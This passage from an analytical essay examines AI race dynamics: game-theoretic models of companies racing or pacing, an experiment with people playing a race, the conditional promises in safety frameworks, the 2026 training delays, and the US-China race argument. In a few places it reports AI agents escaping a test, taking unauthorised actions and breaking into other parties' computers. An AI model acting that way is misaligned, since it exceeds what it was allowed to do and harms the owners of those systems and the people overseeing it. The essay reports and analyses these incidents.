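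The number of companies also determines whether giving them more resources is dangerous. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. If there are few companies, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI less likely to be catastrophic, but if there are many, they spend too little and AGI becomes more likely to be catastrophic. Restricting access to chips could therefore make an industry with few companies less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in mergers and in a cautious public project that would compete with the private ones.

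### Choosing a speed day by day

In these models, each company chooses once and cannot react to its rivals. Real companies watch each other and adjust, which can make restraint easier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress.

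There is also a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between zero and one. If the two companies advance together along the threshold, they move at speed g and face no danger. If the leading company goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The probability of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

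Until then, a company's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. If both companies advance together, each company's profit grows at a rate proportional to α − β.

Take two companies that are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but both now face the hazard. If one company races and the other's path stays the same, the racer's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, because it no longer shares the benefit of speed with a rival. These two amounts divide the possible hazards into three regions:

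- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing from the threshold is not. Both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the risk.
- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing under all circumstances is not. A company in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

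(The hazard can rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh compare these limits with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.)

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma, like those in the invented example, would be glad if somebody stopped them both. In the lowest region, both companies consider faster progress worth the risk, so anyone who wants to slow them down has to do it against their will.

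In the middle region, the companies are in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example with α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, which puts the region's limits at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Two level companies each receive 0.40 per unit of current profit if they pace forever and 0.345 if they race forever. A company with a small lead that slows down against a rival determined to race receives 0.340. Slowing down alone therefore yields about 1.5% less than racing, while pacing together yields 16% more. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows that a company may refuse to slow down alone even when it has little to lose by trying.

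A company that slows down also has to wait to find out whether its trust in its rival was misplaced. Even in the pacing equilibrium, the company behind races until it catches up, and only then slows down. Until that point, the leader would see its rival closing the gap at full speed whether or not the rival was going to slow down later, so an observer could easily conclude that restraint had failed when it was about to succeed.

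Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. But if capabilities are already far enough above the safety threshold, the companies prefer to keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started closer to it. Existing models remain dangerous during a pause, so the companies would have to give up growth for a long time while still exposed to disaster.

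### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Pacing works in this model because if one company speeds up, its rival notices at once and races too, so the first company never gains a lead. In practice, rivals cannot see the models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between a company developing a capability and deploying it. Its rival can see the capability only once it is deployed, so the company can race in secret for the length of the delay. If the delay is six months and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, a company that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot close the gap.

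In the middle region, this temptation makes joint pacing break down if the delay is too long, leaving the companies back in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Delay makes no difference in the other two regions, because no joint pacing survives below the lower limit and it survives any delay above the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy. These are outside assessors, such as METR's, who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. If they reported on progress before deployment, rivals could react sooner, and a company would gain less by cheating.

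Armstrong and colleagues had found that information about capabilities usually raises the risk. The two results are compatible because in the 2013 model a team makes one irreversible choice, so it can use information about a rival's capability only to decide how much safety to give up. Companies that can react over time can also use that information to reward restraint. AI companies release models every few weeks and respond to each other, so the later result seems to fit them better.

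In *Racing to Ruin*, their companion model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops cannot restart and that the danger ends once both have stopped. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both eventually stop. If each finds out only after a delay, each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, they may race until disaster is certain.

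Doubts about the other side's judgment do similar damage, because each company may fear that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If that fear is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster monitoring reassures a company that its rival will respond soon if it stops, but it also gives the company less to lose by waiting for the rival to stop first.

### How much of the haste comes from competition

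Gan (2026) tried to quantify the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, companies pass through a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gives a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capabilities research and serving customers. Companies that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have.

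| Scenario | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
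| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the table would maximise the companies' joint payoff. Gan leaves customers and everyone else out of the calculation, so the 69-month figure does not depend on altruism. Even a rule that delayed takeoff by a year would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

Competing companies have two reasons to go faster. In a race among three, each company counts only a third of the danger its research creates, because the rest falls on the other two. Each also hopes to win the prize ahead of its rivals, although one of the three will win it at any speed. Gan measures the combined effect by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts the delay. Companies acting together would accept a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. A racing company would require 8.3 points,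 of which 7.5 are due to the contest for the prize.

The size of the contest effect depends partly on how Gan set up the model. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it when each company already counts all the danger from its own research closes only 39%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the two figures fall to 69% and 20%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10%, though not for a takeoff at full speed.

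If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. One company's restraint is therefore a poor substitute for a common rule, but the result contradicts the claim that such restraint achieves nothing because the dangerous model appears anyway.

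Most of that benefit comes from the assumption that each company contributes a third of the danger. Even if the other two didn't react to the first company at all, the probability would fall to about 61%. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced company creates danger, so a company that is behind makes nobody safer by slowing down. The more accurate assumption depends on the kind of disaster. Any company with capable agents could let them escape from a test, as OpenAI did, but only the leader can be the first to create a system that nobody can control.

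The models also differ on how rivals respond to restraint. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company's credible commitment to move cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize relative to what every surviving company keeps. Rivals slow down if the prize is relatively large and speed up if it is relatively small. In the standard case, which lies on the boundary between the two, rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint but slow down in response to a large one.

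Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. In the model, if the accord led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing companies would raise the share used for research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the probability would be 4.1%.

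So even with the faster race, the extra safety work would reduce the risk slightly more than one company's restraint would. The conclusion that the race won't slow follows almost directly from how Gan's model works, because each company picks one level of research and keeps to it, so it cannot reward a rival for holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that audits might support pacing even without a speed limit if auditors told each company how far the others had got. However, the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results.

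Gan finds that complete openness would slow the companies as much as a common rule. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, no company could get ahead, so moving faster would not help it win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would take the whole danger into account. Releasing a model's weights months after training it falls well short of complete openness. Companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out, could read whatever the others published.

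### When companies could slow down without a government

Some of these results support the view that the industry can restrain itself. If companies believe the hazard is high enough, each has its own reason to hold back. If the hazard is moderate, they need to see each other's progress and expect the others to hold back too. They could arrange for outside evaluators themselves. Governments would have to force companies to hold back only if the companies thought the hazard was low or their progress stayed hidden for too long.

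But the companies must also agree about the danger. Suppose that in the invented example one company believes x is 0.5 and the other believes it is 1.5. The first races regardless. The second would pace if its rival did, but it knows its rival won't, so it races too. One optimistic company is enough to keep both racing unless the other believes x is above 2. Real companies disagree at least this much, and better monitoring would only confirm to the worried company that its rival was racing.

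Such an optimist is more likely when there are more companies. Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two companies. Those of Gan, Armstrong and colleagues, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow more, but the companies in them do not react to each other over time. None shows that four or five companies with different opinions could settle on pacing, or that they could keep to it after a newcomer arrived. A rule that binds everyone avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the least worried company believes. As Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, that gives a cautious company a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

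How readily companies would slow down also depends on their own interests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to a company only because it ends the company's profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to society. An accident that hurts outsiders but leaves the industry in business, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, would hardly deter them.

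## Evidence on how competition affects safety decisions

Formal models of AI races assume that competitors react to each other in particular ways, but for years hardly anyone tested this on real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported a direct test. AI companies' written promises and the delays they have accepted provide a second kind of evidence.

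### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

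The company in front at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. A company that finished behind faced no such risk.

The rules give the following average scores over nine rounds to a company that makes the same choice every time:

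| Maximum risk | Both choose Safe | Both choose Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, a player who sticks to one choice does best by matching the rival, as in an assurance game.

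Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people who disliked gambling to play more safely, but found no evidence that they did. Players often chose Unsafe even at 90%, where two players who always choose it can expect about 7 points each instead of 59.

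The more interesting results came from analyses that the researchers had not planned. Players mostly reacted to each other. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it next were about 1.8 times as high as if the rival had chosen Safe. (This is for a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe.)

The finding about falling behind, which gave the study its title, is less certain. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result only just reached statistical significance, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these associations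 do not establish causation.

If the reaction to rivals is real, it gives some support to both sides of the argument. One careless company can lead others to be careless, but a rival that plays safe also makes safe play more likely. People who behave like this might keep to a joint slowdown if they could see it working.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven AI models as players. The team included Fernández Domingos and Han, so this was not an independent check. They first tested whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate the payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing only the required answer format, could change its choice.

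AI models that chose Unsafe about equally often could differ in how they responded to the level of risk, their rivals' moves and their own position in the race. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect, although most formal models predict that it makes a race more dangerous. This is very weak evidence against the formal models, because players that cannot keep track of the score are not making the calculation those models describe.

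Neither experiment can show how much competition matters, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the same technology alone. The setback also hurt only the company that caused it, while the danger that worries the petitioners would affect everyone. The players were members of the public, 44% of them South African, with no shareholders, regulators or safety staff to answer to. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, funded Han's work on the subject, though the failed predictions suggest that the researchers did not skew their results to suit the funder.

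### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability calls for. The frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all mention rivals, which suggests that these companies expect to take rivals into account when making safety decisions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) contains the plainest clause on responding to competitors. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the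 other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day of its publication.

These conditions are stricter than the critics' shorthand suggests, since OpenAI could not use the clause in secret without breaking its own rules. But the first condition gets easier to meet as the situation gets worse, because once a dangerous model is freely available, a second one adds less to the total risk. The last condition then allows OpenAI to keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of its most careless competitor. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI does not have to announce when they do so.

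OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the higher of its two danger thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. The announcement still cited the existing framework.

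Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last revised in April 2026, is vaguer. It warns that some of the company's safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is true of security against theft, for example, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model can steal another's. The passage does not explicitly allow DeepMind to relax its safeguards, but it gives a reason to do so.

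Anthropic has changed its position the most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's first policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That commitment did not depend on what other developers did. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still opened by describing a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards.

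On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier safety policy with one that separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally" because it fears leaving the race to less careful companies. It adds that a company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

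What remains of the pause is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July edition. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
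- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause when several companies are close together and some of them are careless or secretive, which is the case that most resembles the present. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can prove that a rival has behaved badly, whereas one of Anthropic's conditional promises requires proof that its rivals have behaved well. Such proof is very hard to get when companies hide their best models.

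Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise because it expected rivals to move ahead without strong safeguards, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". That is direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions, even at the company that has written most about resisting competitive pressure. The change has a decent defence, since a promise that the company would break under pressure is worth little and might mislead governments into thinking the problem is solved.

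### The delays of 2026 and what they cost

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

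Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in July in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions, and it suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' July petition for the two companies' pauses. The incidents are a simpler explanation, because a company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has good reason to stop regardless of what its competitors are doing.

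OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of voluntary restraint. The company had planned to release the model in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay to customers was a matter of weeks.

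On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

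Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributed Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

That difference is the closest thing available to a measurement of the competitive effect. The restraint a company says it will accept alone is between about a sixth and a quarter of what it says it would accept if everyone were bound. The comparison is rough because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen it, and because people who propose laws often ask for more than they expect to get.

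How much Anthropic gave up is also hard to establish. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it had put off a training run by more than a month. The programmer accepts that there was a delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic released two new models on schedule ten days before its shares began trading. Those releases are only weak evidence that Anthropic gave up little, because a delay in pre-training affects the following year's products rather than November's.

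Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The shares had slipped below their offer price of $83 in the week before the delay became news. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9% to $106.45, adding roughly $14 billion to the value of the shares sold in the offering alone.

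Nobody can say how much of that rise was due to the delay, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock the same day. But investors clearly did not treat six weeks as a disaster. A company can therefore slow down without ruin, at least if it is a market leader and the delay is short. The delays so far have been shorter than the usual gap between competitors, and they do not show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

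OpenAI complained on the same day that its summer pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). That is the position of a player in an assurance game who cannot see the other player's move.

Axios reported in late November that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. The report relied on people inside the companies and does not establish how many hold these views. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that Amodei had since confirmed part of the Axios report by acknowledging that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule.

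Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from misuse, but it does not necessarily slow the race, because the company can still use the model to build the next one. This is why the 14-day wait matters more than its length suggests. Withholding also leaves rivals unsure of the company's progress. This may make them more nervous, and Fudenberg and Koh found that such uncertainty makes joint restraint harder.

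### Do rivals copy good practice?

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this the "Race to the Top" and describes how it works through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure.

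He concedes that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The account of the recruits is his own recollection, and it makes his company look good.

The publication dates of the safety frameworks offer a way to test the claim. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt one, in May 2024, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks share a basic design, in which a company names dangerous abilities in advance and ties safeguards to them.

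The practice of publishing safety frameworks spread quickly. Imitation plausibly explains the first few, but the later ones are harder to credit to it, because governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 obtained promises from sixteen companies to publish such frameworks. None of the twelve developers that METR lists as having published one is Chinese, so whatever pressure there was to publish had not reached the rivals that American companies most often cite as a reason to hurry.

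It also matters what the companies copied. Publishing a framework demands little of a company, but an unconditional promise to stop could make it lose its place in the market. Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a "collective-action problem" in February 2025, OpenAI added its competitor clause in April, and even Anthropic abandoned its promise to stop ten months later, giving the same reason. The companies may have reached this position separately, but their frameworks grew more alike by becoming more conditional on one another, which is not what Amodei means by a race to the top.

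On 30 September 2026, Google restricted early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview in April. It offered the model to the American government first and planned to collect testers' reports before a wider release. Google may have been following Anthropic's example. But according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a report on the Slovenian news site 24ur, Google announced the plan one day after its chief executive had signed voluntary safety commitments alongside President Trump. Those commitments may also have influenced the decision.

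## The argument that a country cannot afford to fall behind

Companies that distrust each other can ask a government to bind them all. The United States and China have no authority above them that could do the same, so some people who would accept oversight of AI companies in principle oppose it as long as China is competing. Their argument has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI will give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals.
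2. China wants that advantage and won't hold back if the United States does.
3. Oversight would slow American developers enough to lose the lead.
4. Falling behind China would be worse than the added danger of going fast.

The conclusion that the United States should reject such oversight depends on all four premises. For example, if American developers could keep their lead under oversight, China's hostility or ambition would be no reason to reject it.

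### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of the argument in June 2024. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and wanted America to be far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on safety. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

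The Trump administration took up this argument in 2025. At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", which predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, but also for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reported that Trump warned in November that China could "easily catch" America if each state regulated AI separately.

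In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he told an audience in Washington that there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he also said America couldn't pause because "China won't pause".

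Four days later Amodei published his call to slow down, which Altman and Musk supported. Trump replied on 13 September. He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen", and said he wanted to stay ahead of China (NDTV's *Trump Rejects Calls To Slow AI Development Amid Race With China*). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks (ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*).

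House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", but he said it was fine for AI companies to slow down on their own (TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). David Sacks also told the companies to go ahead and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*.

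These two replies are hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because America would lose the same amount of progress whether Congress ordered a slowdown or the companies chose it. Johnson and Sacks could answer that companies can reverse a decision faster than Congress can repeal a law. Without that answer, their position makes sense only if they expected the companies to do very little.

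Amodei accepts a milder version of the argument. In a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier* quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects Chinese projects to take risks with alignment that American companies are trying to avoid. He thinks that even if those projects succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. But he concludes that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead without falling behind. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead, and that their main task is to avoid squandering a large advantage in computing power. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors were weaker.

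### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

In a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Amodei argued that AI could give a country a decisive advantage. He predicted that by 2027 frontier AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses contained in a data center". Such AI could design both weapons and better AI, so a lead of a few months might grow. According to Rendall and colleagues, analysts worry that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence so good that the enemy's nuclear weapons no longer deterred anyone.

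Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, objects that people who talk about a lead seldom say what the lead is in, how large it is or how long it would last. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots and uses AI in more of its factories. A country with a better model still needs minerals, energy, factories and trained soldiers to field drones. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spying might also make any lead short, though OpenAI apparently didn't need it to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within about a month.

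These objections are strong against the kind of lead a country could have today, but weaker if AI starts to speed up science and engineering in general, because the leader could then use it to overcome shortages of robots or factories. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a country one year behind would be missing ten years of progress at the old speed. That is a serious military gap, although it's not obvious that it would allow the leader to disarm a nuclear power.

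But an AI powerful enough to overcome armies and factories would be very hard to control. Bauschard points out that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control in one part of his essay, yet assumes in the part about China that AI will keep obeying the state.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes a race to build it self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose would have reason to attack before the leader finished. The leader would be hurrying to build something it might not be able to control. If it succeeded, the few people in charge would have enough power to endanger democracy at home.

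The danger of attack is the most doubtful of these. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. They expect the risk to rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and if a crisis arose over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If a government announces that the winner will take everything, its rival may believe it, which makes an attack more likely.

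### Is China racing, and would it stop?

The second premise combines a claim about what China wants with a claim about what China would do if America slowed down. Some evidence supports the claim about what China wants. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China pursued leadership because it would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (NDTV Profit). On the day of Bessent's speech, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies of large-scale distillation from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge.

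None of this shows that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first. Wu was describing a company's plans, and companies have an incentive to impress investors. Gao spoke of preventing another country's dominance, as one would expect from a state that felt threatened. Distillation only helps a developer catch up with its competitors.

Chinese policy documents give mixed evidence about the government's aims. Its 2017 plan sought leadership, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 put more weight on using the technology. The main targets were for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are consistent with preparing for a sprint to superintelligence, but also with seeing AI mainly as a way to modernise industry.

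*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, goes further. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that China has not imposed the secrecy and controls on technology that characterised the nuclear arms race, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in the policies they recommend. American officials who say that nothing else would matter if China won have nonetheless allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions.

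Talk of a race can also help to start one. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), arguing that the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, another sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less secure. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring this and creating the danger he wants to avoid.

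A defender of the premise can concede much of this. China's public documents would not mention a secret project, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China behaves in public. More importantly, China could overtake a country that has stopped just by carrying on as it is, without racing. Its leaders might also become much more interested in superintelligence once AI had proved effective in war.

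How China would respond to American restraint is therefore the more important question, and nobody knows the answer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes a way to find out. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

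This would use up some of the lead, and China might negotiate slowly on purpose. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and China's foreign ministry dismissed his September appeal as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But alongside the appeal he had also warned of the danger of a Chinese lead, so the reply is weak evidence of how China would respond to a better offer.

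### The German bomb and the missile gap

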